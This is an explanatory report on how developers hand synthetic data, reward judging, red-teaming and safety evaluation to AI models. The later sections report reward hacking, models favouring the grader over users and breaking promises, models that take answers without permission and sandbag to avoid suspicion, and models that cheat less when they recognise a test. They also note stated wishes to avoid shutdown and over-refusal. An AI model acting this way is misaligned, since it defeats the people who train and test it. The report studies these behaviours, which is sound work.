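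The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too small on average. With *n* numbers, its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the previous variance, which is 0.99 times when *n* is 100. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs that keep much more variance pull that average up, and a typical run ends nearer 13%. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Numbers from at least one end of the original distribution more or less stop appearing. In a language model, the equivalent would be losing rare facts and unusual phrasing. Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, saw this kind of decline when they trained successive versions of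 a small language model, each on the previous version's output.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that these experiments discard the original data, which a real developer would have no reason to do. Suppose that each new distribution is instead fitted to all the numbers so far, including the original 100. By the *k*th fit, the newest batch makes up only 1/*k* of the pool, and the expected variance falls by 1/(100*k*²). The loss is 1% at the first fit, 0.25% at the second and 0.11% at the third. The total loss stays below π²/600, or about 1.6%, however many fits follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar bound for linear regression, and in their experiments small language models trained on accumulated data did not collapse.

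The reply is convincing as long as developers can tell which text is original. Original text is getting harder to identify among recent web pages, but Common Crawl has copies of pages from long before chatbots. Rephrasing should also be safer than having a model write freely, because each rewrite starts from a real page. Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and found no decline with rephrased text, though mixtures with textbook-style text showed the patterns the theory predicts.

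*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that mixing in synthetic data throughout training can leave an error that never goes away. Training on the synthetic data first and finishing on real data can reduce that error, and experiments with very small language models gave the same result. NVIDIA used the opposite order when it tested its synthetic questions at the end of training. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict, because NVIDIA wanted to add particular skills, while the theory is about matching real text.

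### Learning from another developer's model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, the developer hands over writing the training data to a model that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) points out that a model trained only on a teacher's text learns quickly at first but ends up no better than the teacher.

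NVIDIA relies heavily on distillation. Its documentation credits much of the synthetic data to Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models, Microsoft's phi-4 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Phi-4 had itself learned from text written by GPT-4, so some of NVIDIA's data comes from a model trained on another model's output. NVIDIA found that some of the teacher models occasionally produced text that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed these outputs with keyword filters. Such filters catch only what someone thought to look for, so they miss any traits passed on through harmless-looking text.

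Legal conditions can also carry over from the models that write the data to the models trained on it. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), anyone who releases a model trained on one of NVIDIA's synthetic datasets must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

Distillation without permission became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people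 familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Without access to the companies' training data, outsiders can't determine how much it contributed.

### Dates of the handover

OpenAI trained some of its 2022 models partly on model-written answers, but human graders had read and approved each answer. The table starts with methods that did not need a person to check every example.

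| | Post-training examples | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | December 2022, Self-Instruct | June 2023, phi-1's textbooks |
| First production use | May 2023, when Anthropic described training Claude on answers it had revised itself | April 2024, Microsoft's phi-3 |
| Majority use | June 2024, Nemotron-4 340B | December 2024, phi-4; no published figure for the largest models |

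People still decide which skills the data should teach, which models write it, and how much of it goes into the mixture.

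## Judging a model's answers during training

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that follows the written examples, rewards a model for good answers of its own. A single run can need hundreds of thousands of scores, too many for people to give without delaying the run. Developers first handed the scoring to models that imitate human judges. They then handed it to general-purpose models that follow written instructions, and to ordinary programs where answers can be checked mechanically.

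### Reward models

The usual method goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a scoring rule to those choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, applied the idea to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model altered to output a single number, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.

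The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. If answers A and B have rewards *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

When two answers have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

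The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors they had not been trained on, so they were nearly as accurate as another contractor would have been.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already hands much of the judging to a model, though its name obscures this. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers in advance, and a reward model trained on their rankings then scored all 256,000 answers that InstructGPT gave during reinforcement learning, so nobody had to read them. People still set the standard, but it existed only as a set of rankings that no one could read as a rule.

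### Constitutional AI

Anthropic replaced some of the rankings with written principles in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started from a model trained only to be helpful, which would happily explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi. Their method has four steps:

1. **Critique.** The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful advice. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
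2. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. The two steps repeat until there are four revisions per prompt, and a freshly pretrained model learns from the revised answers.
3. **AI comparison.** The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model receives them as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label.
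4. **Reinforcement learning.** A reward model learns from these labels and scores answers in the same way as InstructGPT's.

Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, some worked examples and about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and crowdworkers judged the finished models.

The crowdworkers found the model trained on AI labels more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favors the AI labels, because the human labels dated from a time when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers, and for the final test Anthropic told them to prefer answers that engaged with the question. But this is also a good argument for the method, because rewriting a principle takes a minute, and Anthropic's old human labels were out of date once it changed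 its mind about evasiveness.

### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained the smallest PaLM 2 model once on human preferences and once on preferences from the largest PaLM 2 model. The largest model judged each pair of answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. People then compared the results with each other and with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

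| Comparison | Wins for summaries | Wins for helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two kinds of feedback in the table is statistically significant. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with people rating 88% of the answers harmless, against 76% with human feedback and 64% for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds did not improve on human labels alone.

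The transfer of knowledge from a large judge to a smaller model can't fully explain the improvement, since a model trained with a judge its own size still produced summaries that beat the baseline 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues also removed the reward model and had a general-purpose model grade each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which worked at least as well. Summaries of Reddit posts are easy to judge, though, so the result is little evidence of how well these methods would work on long proofs or large programs.

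### Principles become rules

OpenAI had put a general-purpose model into production as a judge by March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a GPT-4 classifier sorted some of the answers by a rubric during training, and the model being trained received extra reward for refusing harmful requests or for not refusing safe ones. The rest of the reward still came from a model of human preferences.

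Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a fuller version. They object that a principle like "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide what is harmful. Human labels had their own problem. Some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. OpenAI's researchers therefore broke the policy into small yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

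total reward = helpfulness reward + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where each *p* is one of those probabilities and each *w* is a weight. A statement that describes bad behaviour gets a negative weight. The researchers fitted the weights on example answers that a model had written to be good or bad in specified ways. The only new human labels were for 518 answers, which they used to tune the judge's instructions.

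On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training with human safety labels. A model trained without safety labels scored 95.8, so the human labels lowered the score, mainly because the model trained on them refused too many harmless requests.

The judge's accuracy on the yes-or-no statements rose with its size, from 44% for the smallest of four models to 68%, 75% and 94% for the larger ones. Unlike filtering, judging an answer against written rules could not be handed over until large models were available.

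By December 2024, OpenAI had removed human labels from the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method. A model receives the relevant safety policy, written by people, with each prompt and writes out its reasoning and answer. A judge model, which can also see the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on the filtered results, so that it learns to recall the policy by itself. The same judge supplies a reward in the reinforcement learning that follows.

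### Ordinary programs take over reasoning

DeepSeek kept judge models out of most of the reasoning training described in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Instead, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against tests. A second rule checked the format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, notes that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because a model under heavy training finds ways to exploit them.

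Training compares the model's answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose the model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer counts as (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one as about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

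This was enough to raise an early version of the model from about 16% to over 70% on a difficult school mathematics competition, without any human examples of reasoning. Here the judge is a program that checks answers against known solutions, rather than a model. A person or a dataset has to supply the solutions, but the program removes people from the judging as thoroughly as a model would.

Grading by program also works only where there is something to check. For its final round of training, DeepSeek brought back reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, which no program could check. It used them for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

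### Rubrics bring the judges back

Most of what people ask of a model has no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rubrics as the way to extend this kind of training to such questions. A rubric is a checklist for one question. A judge model still evaluates the answer, but it does so against the specific items on the checklist.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, published in July 2025, researchers at Scale AI tried this on medicine and science. A model used a good reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the simplest version, the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight. For example, if a question has two essential criteria worth 1.0 each, an important one worth 0.7 and an optional one worth 0.3, an answer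 that meets all but the important one earns 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training with rubrics beat training with a judge that gave only an overall mark, by roughly 30% in relative terms. In the best version, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave one score directly, without the weighted sum.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the same month, judged its own answers during training. The model wrote several answers to an open-ended prompt, and another copy compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics covered general qualities like clarity. Others blocked known tricks by forbidding answers to open with a compliment to the user or explain why they were good. Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that its accuracy on them would carry over to subjective judgments. Moonshot admitted that the rubrics could favour answers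 that sound confident when the question calls for doubt.

Developers in 2026 seem to mix all these rewards. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano using programs that check answers and, for conversation, a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Researchers are still working on how such judges reason. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes supervising the evaluation process, and *RightDiff* (2026) trains judges to base their decisions on the right differences between two answers.

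Pistillo and colleagues claim that companies have handed over nearly all of this work, citing *Deliberative alignment* and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. *Deliberative alignment* covers only safety training, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the share of rewards that comes from people, models and programs. The claim is still probably right, given the costs.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

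A judge model's own preferences can affect its verdicts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared model and human verdicts on chat answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and the first version of Claude favoured its own by about 25 points. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought they had too little data to determine whether models favour their own answers. A model might also rate its own answers highly because they are good.

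In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models favour their own text partly because they recognise it. They asked models to tell their own summaries of news articles from those by other models and people. GPT-4 did this correctly about 74% of the time without any special training. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better at it, and the models' preference for their own summaries grew as their recognition improved. This is decent evidence that self-recognition contributes to the bias, at least for summaries.

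A bias like this distorts a ranking when it occurs in testing, but in training it feeds back into the model, because whatever the judge prefers becomes more common in the next round of answers. The risk is greatest where a model judges itself, as Kimi K2 did. Even a small number of human labels can help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, describes ways to combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with proofs of when the combination recovers what people want. The review notes that whether this works depends on how closely the AI's preferences track human ones, and a developer can find that out only by continuing to collect some human preferences.

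### Models that exploit the reward

Any reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model trained on it for long enough will learn to score well in ways the developer didn't intend. Bai and colleagues saw this in Constitutional AI, where models trained for too long became preachy and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022. They let a large reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then trained language models against the smaller ones. The score from the small reward model kept rising. The score from the large one rose, levelled off and fell. If *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, the true score roughly followed

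true score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the flaws in the reward begin to tell. The score peaks where ln *d* = α/β − 1, and further training does harm. Developers commonly charge the model a penalty for moving away from its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. This slows the journey to the peak but does not repair the reward.

A program that checks answers is harder to sway with flattery than a judge, but a model can still cheat it. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a model it was training on coding tasks had learned to end the program early with a success signal, so that the tests never ran. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects more recent cases. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model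 obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a slightly worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about grading.

### Learning what the grader wants

These cases don't show whether a model has learned a few tricks or something more general. A model that does what its developer wants behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to make what the grader rewards differ from what the developer wants.

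They took four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

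gap = (rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because a model that read them in a prompt might well realise it was being tested.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the grader conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on short Python problems but mixed on longer agent tasks.

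The next experiment involved keeping a promise, which matters more than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
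|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model.

OpenAI never released these snapshots, and safety training might have changed the results. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to please users, their measure still showed it slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They attributed this to weak training, which is plausible but convenient. The measure did respond to known cheating, though. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards showed an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

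The result makes the choice of grader more important. If models learn to optimize for the grader's verdict, a flaw in a judge model affects more than the answers it scores wrongly.

### Who writes the criteria

Models now apply the judging criteria almost everywhere, but people still lead in writing those criteria. Anthropic's researchers chose the 16 principles of 2022 in a way they called "fairly ad hoc". The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long essay on Claude's character and values, with named human authors. OpenAI's published equivalent is its Model Spec.

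The latest Model Spec, from October 2026, drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment for cases the instructions don't cover. In 2024, by contrast, Mu and colleagues wanted to take discretion away from the judge. If OpenAI's judge models work from the new text, they have more to interpret and so decide more of the standard themselves.

Models also help draft the general principles. The acknowledgements in Anthropic's constitution credit several Claude models with comments on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text for the human authors, though the document doesn't show which passages began that way. The general principles are still human work with some AI assistance, but the criteria that decide the score on a particular question increasingly come from a model, because writing rubrics by hand for a million questions is impractical.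 Models wrote the checklists in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules for the reward from a model's reasoning about which answers people prefer.

### Dates of the handover

| | Reward models fitted to human choices | General-purpose judge models |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | June 2017, comparisons of short clips | December 2022, Constitutional AI |
| First production use | 2022, InstructGPT | March 2023, GPT-4 |
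| Majority use | 2022, InstructGPT | December 2024, for the safety training of OpenAI's o-series; no published figure for the whole stage |

People still choose the general principles and decide whether the reward for each task comes from a program, a judge model or a human label.

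## Attacking and testing models before release

Judge models also do much of the scoring in red-teaming and evaluation, and developers use those scores when deciding whether to release a model. Researchers automated red-teaming in early 2022. It needs only a model that can write questions that provoke bad replies and a classifier that can spot those replies. In 2025, researchers also automated whole evaluations, which involve an invented setting and a long conversation.

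### One model questions another

Red-teamers used to be people who typed hostile or tricky messages to a chatbot and noted what went wrong. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a model do this instead. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The method is a simple loop:

1. A second copy of Gopher receives the start of a list of questions to ask someone and continues it.
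2. The chatbot answers each question.
3. A smaller classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive and flags the likely failures.

The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of half a million questions, or 3.7%. Other prompts led it to give out real phone numbers as its own, repeat private text from its training data, and discuss some groups of people more offensively than others. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

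If the classifier doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the loop can produce thousands of examples without anyone noticing. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for a flag, which catches more failures but causes more false alarms. They also found that people and models attack differently. In one set of opening questions written by paid human adversaries, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's first batch. They concluded that the two approaches find different faults and that developers need both.

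### Attacks that repeat themselves

Since over 96% of the questions got a harmless reply, the researchers also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. If the classifier gives a reply probability *r* of being offensive, the attacker's reward is

reward = −ln(1 − *r*)

The attacker's reward is 0.7 when *r* is 0.5, 2.3 when it is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.99, so clearly offensive replies earn the most. The most aggressive version got an offensive reply over 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well. Repeated questions earned as much as new ones, so the reward did not encourage the attacker to look for other weaknesses.

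Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for drifting too far from its starting point. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out the drawback, which is that a strong penalty keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at red-teaming. It adds two terms to the reward:

reward = harm in the reply − penalty for drifting + bonus for unpredictable wording + bonus for novelty

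The novelty bonus shrinks as a question becomes more similar to earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method from Meta and its academic partners, instead sorts attacks into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. It keeps the best attack in each cell, so a very successful one can't displace attacks in other cells. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first uses automated methods to produce a varied list of goals. It then trains the attacker to pursue whichever goal it receives, with a reward for differing from its own past attempts.

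It is hard to design a reward that teaches an attacker to vary its attacks. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that trained attackers can earn a bonus for variety by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unfamiliar attacks stops improving. It proposes rewarding strategies that the attacker has not yet covered. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a variety term to the reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of attack seen in training and raised it on other kinds, which seems a good trade. However, some settings made training collapse for reasons the researchers could not explain. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence of a thorough search, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also tracks the spread of attacks.

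### Tests written by a model

Unlike an attack, which needs to work only once, an evaluation has to measure how often something happens across a fair set of cases. In December 2022 Ethan Perez, by then at Anthropic, and a large group of colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which showed that models could write such sets. In the simplest version, a model writes statements that a person with a given trait, such as a wish for more power, would accept or reject. A second model discards those that don't fit, and the researchers ask the model being tested whether it agrees with the rest.

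The group produced 154 datasets this way and with more elaborate methods. Human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, in some cases more often than with the labels in similar datasets written by people. The tests also turned up new behaviour. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, and more training on human feedback made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Such statements show how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts when it has tools and a task.

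People are not always reliable checkers. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), five crowdworkers rated each model-written scenario, but their ratings were so poor that the researchers trained GPT-3 to rate the scenarios instead. Within months of a model writing the scenarios, a model had also begun to take over reviewing them, and the researchers only checked its ratings against their own judgments.

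### An automated audit

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the rest of the work: building the setting, holding the conversation and reading the result. One of its scenarios, which *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reproduces, concerns a user at the start of a manic episode who doesn't realise it. An audit proceeds as follows:

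1. A researcher describes the scenario in a few sentences. Here, the auditor is to play the user and find out whether the target will support irrational or destructive plans.
2. The auditor, a general-purpose model, makes a plan and writes the target's instructions. It then plays the user, and if the scenario needs tools such as email, it invents them and makes up their output. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
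3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as flattery or dangerous behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, lists 38 of these, and the judge has to justify each score by citing particular messages.
4. A researcher reads the transcripts that the judge found most concerning.

The first release of Petri covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran every model through 181 scenarios, and three judges scored every transcript, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model. Nobody could read all of that for every new model, so researchers read a sample that the judges chose and are unlikely to see a failure that the judges overlooked.

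Reading the transcripts showed early on that some models, given enough freedom, tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A whistleblowing score alone would not have shown that the reported acts were harmless. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

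Petri is for finding unexpected behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how common a known behaviour is. One agent studies a description of the behaviour, and then agents devise many scenarios and act them out with the target model. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score at least 7. The researchers say they produced tests of four behaviours and ran them on 16 models in only a few days.

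Bloom's developers tested it by giving ten models secret instructions to behave oddly and comparing each with an ordinary version. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, the odd behaviour was self-promotion, and the ordinary model promoted itself about as much.

The choice of auditor also affects the results. One altered model, which became increasingly peppy over a conversation, scored only about 1 point above the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the auditor, but about 6 points above it with other auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can also change with the background material an auditor receives. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor, with the material it had, failed to bring out the behaviour.

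### How far judges agree with people

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the transcripts in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Opus agreed with people best at the top and bottom of the scale, where agreement matters most for a pass mark. These figures probably overstate the two models' agreement with people somewhat, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

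*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as office workers, provides a larger sample. Human reviewers who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts agreed with 90.4% of them, over 1,909 rulings. That sounds better than it is, because two raters who pass most of the work will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*CoworkerBench* reports a kappa of 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 75% of the time. The judge's agreement was roughly three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. That is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but any single verdict is weak evidence.

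Repeating the judgment doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can be consistently wrong. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, GPT-5's scores varied a good deal, while Claude Sonnet 4's almost never changed. Using judges from several developers, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, is a better safeguard, particularly because some models favor their own answers.

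### Models that help to test themselves

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the model's system card (February 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) could use such access to influence the tests, and warned that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The concern became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents changed the settings of an evaluation.

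Anthropic didn't consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, because its training methods seemed unlikely to produce dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic relied in part on evaluations the model had helped to repair. Still, Anthropic volunteered this information, and a developer that said nothing about its test software might well be using its own models to repair it.

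Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at the leading companies also generate test data and environments, and filter and summarise the findings. According to a summary by hugobowne, Claude Opus 4.6 helped test a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as one of the judges that marked its answers to a mathematics olympiad.

Automated checks can miss cheating as well. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts online. An improved detection program had found 9 answers that the model reached by unintended means and that the first program had missed, plus 11 more in a version of the test that used several agents. The corrections were small, lowering one score from 74.72% to 74.01% and the other from 82.62% to 82.07%, but they show that the published scores depend on how good the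 cheating detector is.

People still made the formal decision. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on dangerous capabilities, and a separate internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed.

### Scenarios that look staged

An audit is informative only if the target model behaves as it would in real use, and invented scenarios often contain clues that they are tests. Some clues, such as sudden unusual authority and access to secret documents, can't be removed without also removing the temptation. Others come from poor scenario design, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool whose outputs contradict each other.

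For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added names, places and background to its scenarios, and added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and makes it rewrite any that seem implausible before the target sees them. The median reduction in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested was 21.7% with the revised scenarios, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. Anthropic tuned these changes against cases in which a model said it was being tested, and had no firm evidence on how much they affected unstated suspicions.

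The changes also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among mundane material.

One way to measure an audit's realism is to show a judge its transcript alongside a real one and ask which is real. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes two techniques that tripled the rate at which audits fooled the judge. In one, a model repeatedly criticises and revises the auditor's messages. The other, called Dish, runs the audit inside the software that real coding agents use. Anthropic has since made Dish an add-on to Petri's third version. It has also handed Petri over to Meridian Labs,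 a non-profit, so that outsiders will see its results as neutral.

The realism measure also has a weakness, because a judge can guess that the more harmful transcript is the test. Anthropic found evidence of this and added real conversations about harmful or distressing subjects to the comparison. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids much of the staging by having the auditor continue real working sessions. Its comparison set of 30 real sessions includes 10 in which a model misbehaved, so that a judge can't identify an audit by misbehaviour alone.

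### Models that recognise a test

Tests have to become more realistic as models get better at recognizing them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compares early and late snapshots from one reinforcement learning run. The model showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases in the early snapshots and 20.6% in the late ones. In one example, it speculated that someone might double-check its answer later.

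A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so Anthropic examines the model's internal activity as well. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model rates how strongly the idea of a test influenced what the target did. A score of 6 or more means that the idea was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts in November 2026. The figures for three earlier models were 36% (Opus 5.5), 35% (Mythos 5.1) and 32% (Opus 5).

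Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Under Claude's constitution, the model should behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and if it did, noticing a test wouldn't invalidate the result. The 43% figure shows that the awareness affected some choice, but not whether it made the model safer, less safe or just more talkative. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signal and run the same scenario again. Anthropic included experiments of this type in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, so the method is available.

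*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Outside testers ran the model on a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without one extra sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
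| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises as a test could understate how much it cheats by a factor of about five. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence is also a much plainer hint than most tests would give.

Anthropic notes that Claude models also often mistake real harmful situations for tests. A model that behaves differently in tests might then treat a real emergency as an exercise.

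### What people still find

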